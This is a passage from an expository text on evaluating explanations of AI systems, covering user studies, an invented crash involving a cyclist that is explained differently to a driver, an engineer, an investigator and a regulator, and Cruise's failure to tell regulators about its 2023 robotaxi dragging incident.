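| Medium | One tree that imitated all 100 | Ten similar listeners and the certainty |

The researchers subtracted each person's incorrect statements from their correct ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. People with the sound and complete explanation got three of the top four scores. This surprised the researchers, who had expected so much information to overwhelm people and the medium explanation to do best. Most people in the medium group scored among the lowest.

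The medium group had only five people, and the others had four each. If the explanations had made no difference, there would still have been about a 12% chance that some group would take at least three of the top four places. Kulesza and colleagues call the study qualitative and report no significance tests, so the ranking is only weak evidence that fuller explanations work better.

Participants' comments during the sessions are more informative because they suggest why some explanations failed. Participants given sound explanations expressed more doubts and questions than the others (an average of 7.0 per person, compared with 3.3), and one went back through her earlier sheets to look for patterns in the trees. The overview of the process seems to have helped. Few participants referred to it, but half of those who did described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other part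 of the explanation. The certainty figures had little visible effect, and only two people mentioned them.

People with the complete but unsound explanation had the second-highest average understanding, but also the three lowest trust scores. They correctly doubted that the single-feature rule was accurate, but they also mistakenly thought that the explanation as a whole left out important information. People with the sound but less complete explanation trusted it more and understood the system less, so a questionnaire about trust would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order for understanding.

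Kulesza and colleagues advise designers whose users won't read a full explanation to give up some soundness and keep completeness. This is sensible for a music service, where a wrong idea about tempo leads at worst to a dull song, but it would be risky for someone approving a car.

### When readers feel they understand

All 17 participants assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One asked whether it considered the lyrics, even though she had read the complete list of features several times. A complete explanation doesn't guarantee that readers will notice what information the system lacks.

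More detail can make this problem harder to see. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) gave 32 people explanations of the data used to train AI systems. The explanations were either summaries or detailed, and the interface either showed everything at once or revealed more on demand. With the detailed versions, people reported more trust, a greater sense of fairness and better understanding. They preferred the detailed versions despite reporting that these took more mental effort.

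Revealing the detail in stages did not effectively reduce the effort, although people felt that they had learned more. Layered explanations may therefore not save readers' attention as designers expect. However, participants in this study had to assess the system's strengths and weaknesses, which gave them a reason to read further.

The main difficulty is finding out whether people understood more. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, acknowledge that judging the accuracy of participants' critiques was a limited test, because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information. Participants also paid attention to only some parts of the detailed explanations. Anik and Bunt worry about the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to think they understand something more deeply than they do. Effort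 was moderate, at 3.5 on a seven-point scale, so an evaluation that measured only effort and satisfaction would not have revealed a problem.

One suggested test compares readers' confidence with their objective understanding. Suppose that readers of a short explanation are 60% confident in their answers on average and get 50% right, while readers of a longer one are 80% confident and get 55% right. Readers of the longer explanation understand slightly more, but they are overconfident by 25 percentage points rather than 10. Whether the longer explanation is better depends on what readers do next. An engineer who will run more tests anyway may benefit from it, while an official about to sign an approval may become too confident to ask for more tests.

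Telling readers what an explanation does not cover can help. For example, an explanation of one medical prediction might add that glucose was the most important factor in this case but may not be in others. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) cautions that such warnings may not be enough, because nobody can list everything an explanation leaves open, and readers have to understand the warnings and apply them.

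A good test should include some questions that the explanation doesn't answer, for which "I can't tell" is the right answer. A passenger who has read only that the car brakes for obstacles within 30 metres should give this answer when asked whether the car will stop at a red light. If most passengers confidently predict that it will, they may be right, but they are relying on knowledge they didn't get from the explanation.

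### Passengers in a driving simulator

One question for self-driving cars is whether passengers should hear about mistakes that don't affect the driving. For *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues put 39 people in a simulator with a virtual reality headset. Each person took three rides of about four minutes, in varying order, while the car announced what it saw and why it acted.

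On one ride the announcements were vague, using "road users" for pedestrians, "vehicles" for both cars and bicycles, and "traffic sign" for a red light. This wording hid any mistakes in recognising objects. On the other two rides the announcements were specific, so passengers could hear when the system misidentified a car as a van or a pedestrian as a cyclist. The car obeyed the traffic rules and avoided collisions on every ride.

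| Ride | Announcements with a mistake | Feeling of safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Hidden | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, few mistakes | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, many mistakes | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

The ratings are averages on a seven-point scale. The clearest result is that anxiety was significantly higher on the ride with many audible mistakes than on either of the others. Passengers could also press a button when they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. They pressed it an average of 4.9 times on that ride, 2.3 on the vague ride and 1.6 on the specific ride with few mistakes.

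The paper's abstract overstates these results. It says that passengers felt safer with specific explanations when the car made few mistakes, and that vague explanations made them feel less safe. But the averages for these two rides are 4.93 and 4.89, and the difference is not statistically significant. The study gives no good reason to prefer specific explanations to vague ones to make passengers feel safer, though it does suggest that specific explanations make passengers uneasy if the car often makes mistakes.

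An earlier paper, *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023), almost certainly reports the same people and so does not add independent support. It describes 39 people who took two rides, one with vague announcements and one with specific announcements. The two papers give identical numbers of men, women, licensed drivers and people with experience of virtual reality, and the lengths of the two rides and the average ratings also match exactly.

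The statistics also indicate that the two papers report on the same passengers. Both papers rank the rides for each passenger and report the average ranks. With two rides, each passenger's ranks are 1 and 2, so no ride can average above 2. Yet the 2023 paper gives average safety ranks of 2.15 and 2.22. Adding the 1.63 for the third ride in the 2024 paper gives 6, the sum of the ranks 1, 2 and 3. The 2023 ranks therefore appear to come from the analysis of all three rides, and a review of the evidence should count 39 passengers, not 78.

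The 2023 paper reports one significant difference between the two rides. Passengers had a stronger wish to take over when the announcements were specific (p = 0.037), possibly because they could compare the car's reasons with what they would have done. The 2024 paper finds a significant difference only between the vague ride and the one with many mistakes. The 2023 paper also concludes that both kinds of announcement make passengers feel safer, but it relies on earlier studies for this, because nobody in its own study rode without announcements.

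Greater anxiety may be a reasonable response. The mistakes in the simulator were harmless by design, but in the Tempe crash, changing labels were a sign of a dangerous weakness. Someone who hears a car confuse pedestrians with cyclists therefore has reason to worry that such a mistake will one day matter. The experiment measured how passengers felt about the car, not whether they could predict its behaviour or notice a dangerous mistake. Only two of the 39 passengers had ridden in a self-driving car before, and none could take over, so the ratings also don't show what an experienced operator would do.

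### Correcting a driver's idea of a real car

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, tested explanations in a real vehicle on private ground. Its experimental planner, from the driving company Motional, generates 146 possible paths and chooses the one that its network scores as most similar to human driving. The researchers changed the last part of this network in two steps:

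1. A new layer rates each path for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".
2. Another layer calculates the path's score from these ratings alone.

The ratings appear on a screen as percentages. They are a sound explanation of the final choice, because nothing else enters the score at that point, but they don't explain why the network predicts a stopped vehicle ahead. In simulation, the modified planner drove about as well as the original.

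On the test course, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The safety driver thought the cone was the reason, but the displayed rating for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose just before each stop, although there was no such vehicle. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped at the same place again. The display had apparently shown the planner's actual reason for stopping, even though that reason was mistaken.

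The car also stopped near a pick-up area, which the driver thought was the cause. The screen instead showed "close to another vehicle", and the car started moving again after the driver moved it away from some parked cars. The researchers used a different version of the system here, in which the concept ratings ran alongside the original planner without affecting its choice. The agreement between the rating and the car's behaviour therefore supports the explanation, but the design doesn't guarantee that the explanation is correct.

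In the most important case, the car always stopped safely for a cyclist, but the rating for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed the low rating and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the planner had ignored the cyclist and chosen paths that would have led to a collision, and that a separate rule-based system had stopped the car. Just watching the car would have increased the driver's confidence in the planner. The explanation made the driver more careful, which is the kind of change in behaviour that application-grounded evaluation is meant to detect. But the team had no comparison group of drivers without the explanations.

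To test whether the effect extended to other people, Kenny and colleagues showed videos of the three events to 120 people online. Half saw the car's explanation, and the others read only that the car had learned from human drivers. All then rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first idea, on a scale from 1 to 7. Average agreement was 3.37 with the explanation and 5.46 without it, a large and statistically significant difference.

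This result is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. Participants did not have to predict what the car would do next, and someone could give a low rating simply because the explanation had just named a different cause. The explanation practically stated the correct idea, so the researchers avoided asking whether people agreed with it, but the question they did ask has a milder form of the same problem.

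The researchers left a fourth event out of the results. The car braked for no visible reason, and the screen again suggested a stopped vehicle. Further analysis traced the braking to a failure in the part of the planner that generates paths. Participants who saw the explanation had again moved away from the driver's idea, and the difference was statistically significant. The explanation had persuaded people even though it gave the wrong cause, so a change of mind does not show that an explanation is good. A prediction task would have been a more demanding test. For example, participants could have said whether the car would still stop after somebody removed the cone, and the researchers could have compared their answers with the video of what happened.

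The concept ratings were also often wrong about the surroundings. When the system reported a concept, it was correct only 23% of the time on average across concepts, and almost never for cyclists. Kenny and colleagues regard such errors as useful information about the planner's weaknesses, which is reasonable for an engineer who can investigate them. But a passenger who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" on an empty road needs to know that the screen shows what the planner has detected, and that this may be wrong.

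### How many readers, and in what setting

The limit of about 3/*n* from road testing applies to *n* readers as well as *n* miles. Even if all 39 passengers in the simulator had passed a comprehension test, the explanation might still have misled about 7% of people like them. To show that fewer than one reader in 20 misunderstands a warning, a company needs 59 people in a row to understand it. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 misunderstands it, the company needs nearly 3,000 in a row.

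Groups of four are much too small for comparisons. If three of four people succeed, the true success rate could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. Small studies are better for finding out how people go wrong. Kulesza and colleagues learned from a single participant's question about lyrics that a complete list of features can still leave readers unsure whether the system uses something not on the list. A designer could respond by adding a sentence on what the system ignores.

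The people in the test also have to resemble the readers. Testing 3,000 volunteers with videos would give a precise result, but it might not hold for operators in a car. A simulator is closer to real driving and lets researchers stage failures that would be too dangerous on a road. But participants know that nobody can get hurt, and they are usually alert because the experiment is new to them. A four-minute ride can't show whether an operator will still read the screen after months of uneventful trips, or will be distracted by a phone, as the operator in Tempe was.

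A company could test for this by adding recorded drives to its operators' normal shifts, planting an error in some of the explanations, and counting how many errors the operators report. Using recordings is safer than planting errors in a moving car, where a false message could cause a crash. If operators catch nine errors out of ten in their first week and four out of ten after six months, adding detail to the explanation is unlikely to fix the decline.

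## One missed cyclist explained to four readers

When a partly automated car fails to recognise a cyclist, its driver, an engineer, a crash investigator and a regulator may all ask why, but they need very different answers. The event below is invented and builds on the example of the unrecognised cyclist from Beaudouin and colleagues.

The car is driving itself along a city street at 13.4 metres per second (48 km/h) while its driver supervises. A courier with a large square box on her back has stopped her bicycle in the lane and is waiting to turn. The car has a modular system, and the following happens:

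1. Lidar registers a solid object when the cyclist is 85 metres away.
2. The network that labels camera images does not recognise her, because the box hides most of her outline.
3. The car drops stationary objects without a label from its list of obstacles, a rule that keeps it from braking for steam. The planner therefore has no reason to slow down.
4. A separate check compares the lidar readings with the list. It sounds an alarm once an unlabelled object has been in the lane for three seconds. By then the cyclist is 45 metres ahead.
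5. The driver brakes 2.5 seconds later. The car hits the cyclist at 23 km/h and breaks her leg.

The designers specified that the car should brake for cyclists, but not what it should do about a solid object it cannot classify. They also let the separate check sound an alarm but not brake, because they worried about needless emergency stops, as Uber did before the Tempe crash.

### The driver: one word in time

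At 13.4 m/s, with the brakes slowing the car by 6 m/s every second, the stopping distance is

*v*² / (2*a*) = 13.4² / (2 × 6) ≈ 15 metres.

The driver therefore has to start braking within 30 metres, which the car covers in about 2.2 seconds. Reacting takes up most of that time. The engineering consultancy Exponent reviews research on reaction times in its analysis of a San Francisco robotaxi crash, an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator. Exponent reports that most drivers respond within 1.5 seconds to an easily identified hazard straight ahead, but take about two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

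| Reaction time | Time left for a message | Result if the driver starts reacting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 0.7 s | Stops 10 m short of the cyclist |
| 2.0 s | 0.2 s | Stops 3 m short |
| 2.5 s | None | Hits her at 23 km/h |
| 3.0 s | None | Hits her at 40 km/h |

Even in the best case, a driver who reads four words a second has time for about three words, and must look away from the road to read them. The message that Beaudouin and colleagues recommend, that the car has not recognised the cyclist, would take nearly two seconds to read, which is too long at this moment. A picture is no better. Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, doubts that a driver would respond immediately to a heatmap of the image areas a network relied on.

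A network can't signal that it has missed a cyclist, however the explanation is worded, so the warning has to come from a part of the car that doesn't depend on the label. Here that part is the lidar check, which can detect an object but not identify it as a cyclist.

The driver therefore gets a loud tone and one word during the drive, and the reasons before and after it.

> **Before:** This car sometimes fails to recognise cyclists and other obstacles, and then it does not brake. If the alarm sounds, brake at once. Do not wait for the alarm, because it may come too late.
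>
> **During:** BRAKE
>
> **After:** The cameras did not recognise the cyclist, so the car did not brake for her. The alarm came from a separate check.

The main drawback is false alarms, since drivers who hear too many will start to ignore them. The three-second wait reduces false alarms, but the car travels 13.4 metres during each second of waiting. To test the warning, the company could stage the event in a simulator and measure the time from alarm to braking rather than how safe the drivers feel.

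### The engineer: a cause to fix

Beaudouin and colleagues point out that it is just as unreasonable to expect engineers to debug a system when they are told only that there was an obstacle. An engineer has to find out what to change, and can spend days doing so. The explanation has to cover everything between the sensors and the planner that could make the car miss a cyclist in this way, but it can leave out steering and route planning.

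Because the design is modular, the engineer can read the line of code that deletes unlabelled objects, but has to run experiments to understand the labelling network. The network gave the courier a score of 0.35 for "cyclist", below the threshold of 0.5. When the engineer edits the box out of the image, the score rises to 0.81. The engineer also runs the network on stored recordings to see whether the same is true of other cyclists.

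> The labelling network missed 18 of 60 cyclists with boxes on their backs (30%) and 6 of 600 other cyclists (1%). Removing the box from the crash image raised the score from 0.35 to 0.81. In the crash, the car deleted the lidar object because the object was stationary and had no label. We have not tested other loads, such as child seats.

This takes perhaps a week of work, plus storage for the recordings. The explanation stays inside the company, so trade secrets are no obstacle. A good test is to have the engineer predict which cyclists the network will miss in 50 new recordings, and then run the network on them. If the box is the cause, training on more pictures of people with boxes should also reduce the misses.

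### The investigator: what happened, and what would have prevented it

Gilpin and colleagues distinguish "inside" explanations, which help experts debug a system, from "outside" explanations, which answer the questions that police, insurers and injured people ask. After a crash, people want to know why it happened and whether anyone could have avoided it. Gilpin and colleagues consider the second question harder to answer.

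The investigator needs a local explanation of this one crash, and it has to be sound because a court may rely on it. It has to cover both the car and the driver, since leaving out the three-second wait would benefit the carmaker and leaving out the slow reaction would benefit the driver.

> Lidar registered the cyclist 6.7 seconds before the impact. The cameras did not label her, so the car removed her from its list of obstacles. The alarm sounded 3.7 seconds before the impact, after a built-in wait of three seconds. The driver braked 2.5 seconds after the alarm. If the wait had been two seconds, the same driver would have stopped about 10 metres short of her. If the car had kept her on its list, it could have stopped without the driver.

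The main requirement is extra storage. The decision log has to keep discarded objects as well as those the planner used, and the investigator needs the camera images to establish that the object was a person.

The investigator can check part of the account against physical evidence, for example by testing whether the damage to the bicycle fits an impact at 23 km/h. A second investigator could also reconstruct the crash from the raw records without seeing the explanation. If the two accounts differ, at least one of them is incomplete or wrong.

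### The regulator: a rule that affects every car

The regulator has to decide whether the other cars with this software may stay on the road. That depends, roughly, on whether they brake for any solid object in their lane, so the explanation has to list the known exceptions. The courier's score of 0.35 is of little use for this decision.

The law may require a report, but the report mostly covers the event. In the United States, makers of partly automated cars have to report certain crashes to the road safety agency, NHTSA. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise (2024) quotes the reporting requirement, which says the report must describe the "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A company could give those details accurately without mentioning the rule about unlabelled objects, so the regulator may have to ask for more.

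> Up to version 7 of the software, the car ignores stationary objects in its lane if the cameras cannot label them. About 20,000 cars use version 7. Cyclists with large boxes are the biggest affected group that we know of. We have not tested people sitting in the road or fallen loads. Version 8 brakes for every solid object in the lane. It missed none of 600 newly recorded cyclists with boxes, so its miss rate for them is probably below 0.5%. Needless hard braking has risen from once to three times per 100,000 km.

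The last sentence matters because the change has a drawback, and the regulator should be able to judge whether the benefit justifies it. The 0.5% figure comes from the 3/*n* limit and applies only to cyclists like those in the recordings.

To test this explanation, the company could ask the regulator's staff whether version 7 would brake in some new cases. If the cameras fail to label a person sitting in the road, the right answer is no. If they fail to label a moving cyclist, the right answer is "I can't tell", because the explanation covers only stationary objects. If staff confidently answer yes or no about the cyclist, the company should add a sentence about moving objects.

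### The four explanations compared

| Reader | Contains | Omits |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | A command during the drive; before and after it, the fact that the car can miss cyclists and did | Scores, rules, how often it happens |
| Engineer | The network's score, the effect of the box, miss rates for two groups, the deletion rule | The driver's reaction, legal responsibility |
| Investigator | A timeline of car and driver, and two changes that would have prevented the crash | How the network calculates its scores, miss rates across the fleet |
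| Regulator | The general rule, the cars affected, untested cases, evidence for the new version and its side effect | The details of this crash, individual scores |

Real readers also differ in what they ask. In *Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs*, Patel (2026) interviewed 26 people, including pedestrians, drivers, legal experts, first responders and AI developers, about crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot disengaged shortly before the car hit a stationary emergency vehicle. Patel concludes that whether an explanation is sufficient depends first on people's needs, though the system and the context also matter. The interviews are good evidence of what people want to know, but not of whether they could use the answers.

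### The same crash in an end-to-end car

An end-to-end version of this car would have no score for "cyclist", no list of obstacles and no deletion rule, so most of the engineer's explanation would not apply. The engineer could still edit recordings and compare the resulting plans.

> The car failed to brake for 18 of 60 cyclists with boxes. With the box edited out, it braked for 16 of these 18. We do not know whether the network fails to tell these cyclists from the background or treats them as harmless.

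This identifies the same dangerous group, but the engineer still can't tell which of two quite different faults to fix. The network has no rule to delete, so the company would have to retrain it. That might change how the car behaves elsewhere, so the company would need to repeat its other tests.

The investigator no longer has the middle of the timeline. The record still shows when the driver braked and, if the car has a separate lidar check, when the alarm sounded. But the investigator now needs an experiment to explain why the car didn't brake.

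> Erasing the cyclist from the sensor data did not change the car's plan, so the plan did not depend on her. When we replaced her with a cyclist without a box, the car planned to stop.

Both statements are sound if the edits are realistic, and they may be enough to settle who was responsible. But to get them, the investigator needs the full sensor data and the exact version of the software.

### What Cruise left out

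Each explanation in the invented case leaves out what its reader does not need, but Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, left out something its regulators badly needed.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The collision threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres), dragging her underneath.

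Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what it told regulators. According to the firm's report, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. But in their first meetings with NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), Cruise's staff didn't mention it. They planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In the NHTSA meeting, the connection was poor, and the presenter paused the video at the impact and never resumed it. The DMV says the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel thinks Cruise probably played the full video but that officials may not have been able to see the end.

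NHTSA received the full video later that day. Cruise then filed a written report that left out the dragging, and its ten-day update left it out too. NHTSA held that both reports broke the rule about post-crash details, even though it already had the video.

Accounts conflict about Cruise's briefing for the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). In a CPUC (2023) declaration, a staff member states that Cruise's representative neither mentioned the dragging nor offered to share any video on 3 October, but Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel that the commission had declined to watch the video. A second CPUC declaration states that the commission received the video on 19 October, two weeks after it requested information.

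#### Why the car moved

Exponent, which Cruise hired for the technical analysis, traced the movement through the system:

1. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that supply the tracking could see only the pedestrian's raised leg. The collision detection system therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.
2. It classified the collision as a side impact. This made the car pull over instead of making an emergency stop.
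3. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the system did not accept the position and moved on.
4. The car finally stopped because one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others, which the software treated as a fault. It had briefly detected the pedestrian's legs but never identified a person under the car.

Exponent thinks that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided the first impact either, but that an attentive one would have checked before driving on. The analysis depends on Cruise's data, though its findings are unflattering to the company. As in the Tempe case, the car's separate parts made the error traceable.

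#### Missing facts and missing explanations

Anyone who watched the full video could report the fact that the car dragged her 20 feet, without knowing how the software worked. "The system mistook a frontal impact for a side impact" explains the system's behavior, and establishing it took an investigation. Exponent's report is dated 12 December, more than two months after the crash. Regulators could reasonably wait for that explanation, but not to learn that the car had dragged her.

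Cruise's answers fell short in the second way too. On 16 October, officials asked why the car had moved forward. Cruise replied that the collision had triggered a manoeuvre to the side of the road. This was sound, but it left out that the system had chosen the wrong manoeuvre. Two employees also recalled that someone had told the DMV on 3 October about a "minimal risk condition", the technical term for a safe, controlled stop. The meeting notes don't mention this, and Quinn Emanuel observes that nobody would have learned from the term that a person was trapped under the car.

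The penalties were mostly for withholding facts. NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million for the two reports. The state commission's penalty was $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum. A CPUC ruling shows that this was $7,500 for each of 15 days and that Cruise had offered $75,000. In a federal criminal case, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, charged Cruise with providing a false record to NHTSA. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

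Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update the faulty software. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October because it objected to the omission and also considered the cars a danger to the public.

Whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone is less clear. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead, and it blamed poor leadership and bad judgment. But the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024) adds that the firm's report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. The later criminal charge included an intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, and Claims Journal (2024) reports that Cruise admitted submitting a false report for that purpose. This is stronger evidence than the company's own review, although it was not tested at trial.

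In its report of 3 November, Cruise corrected the omission by adding that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary". The company could have written this a month earlier, before anyone had explained the software.
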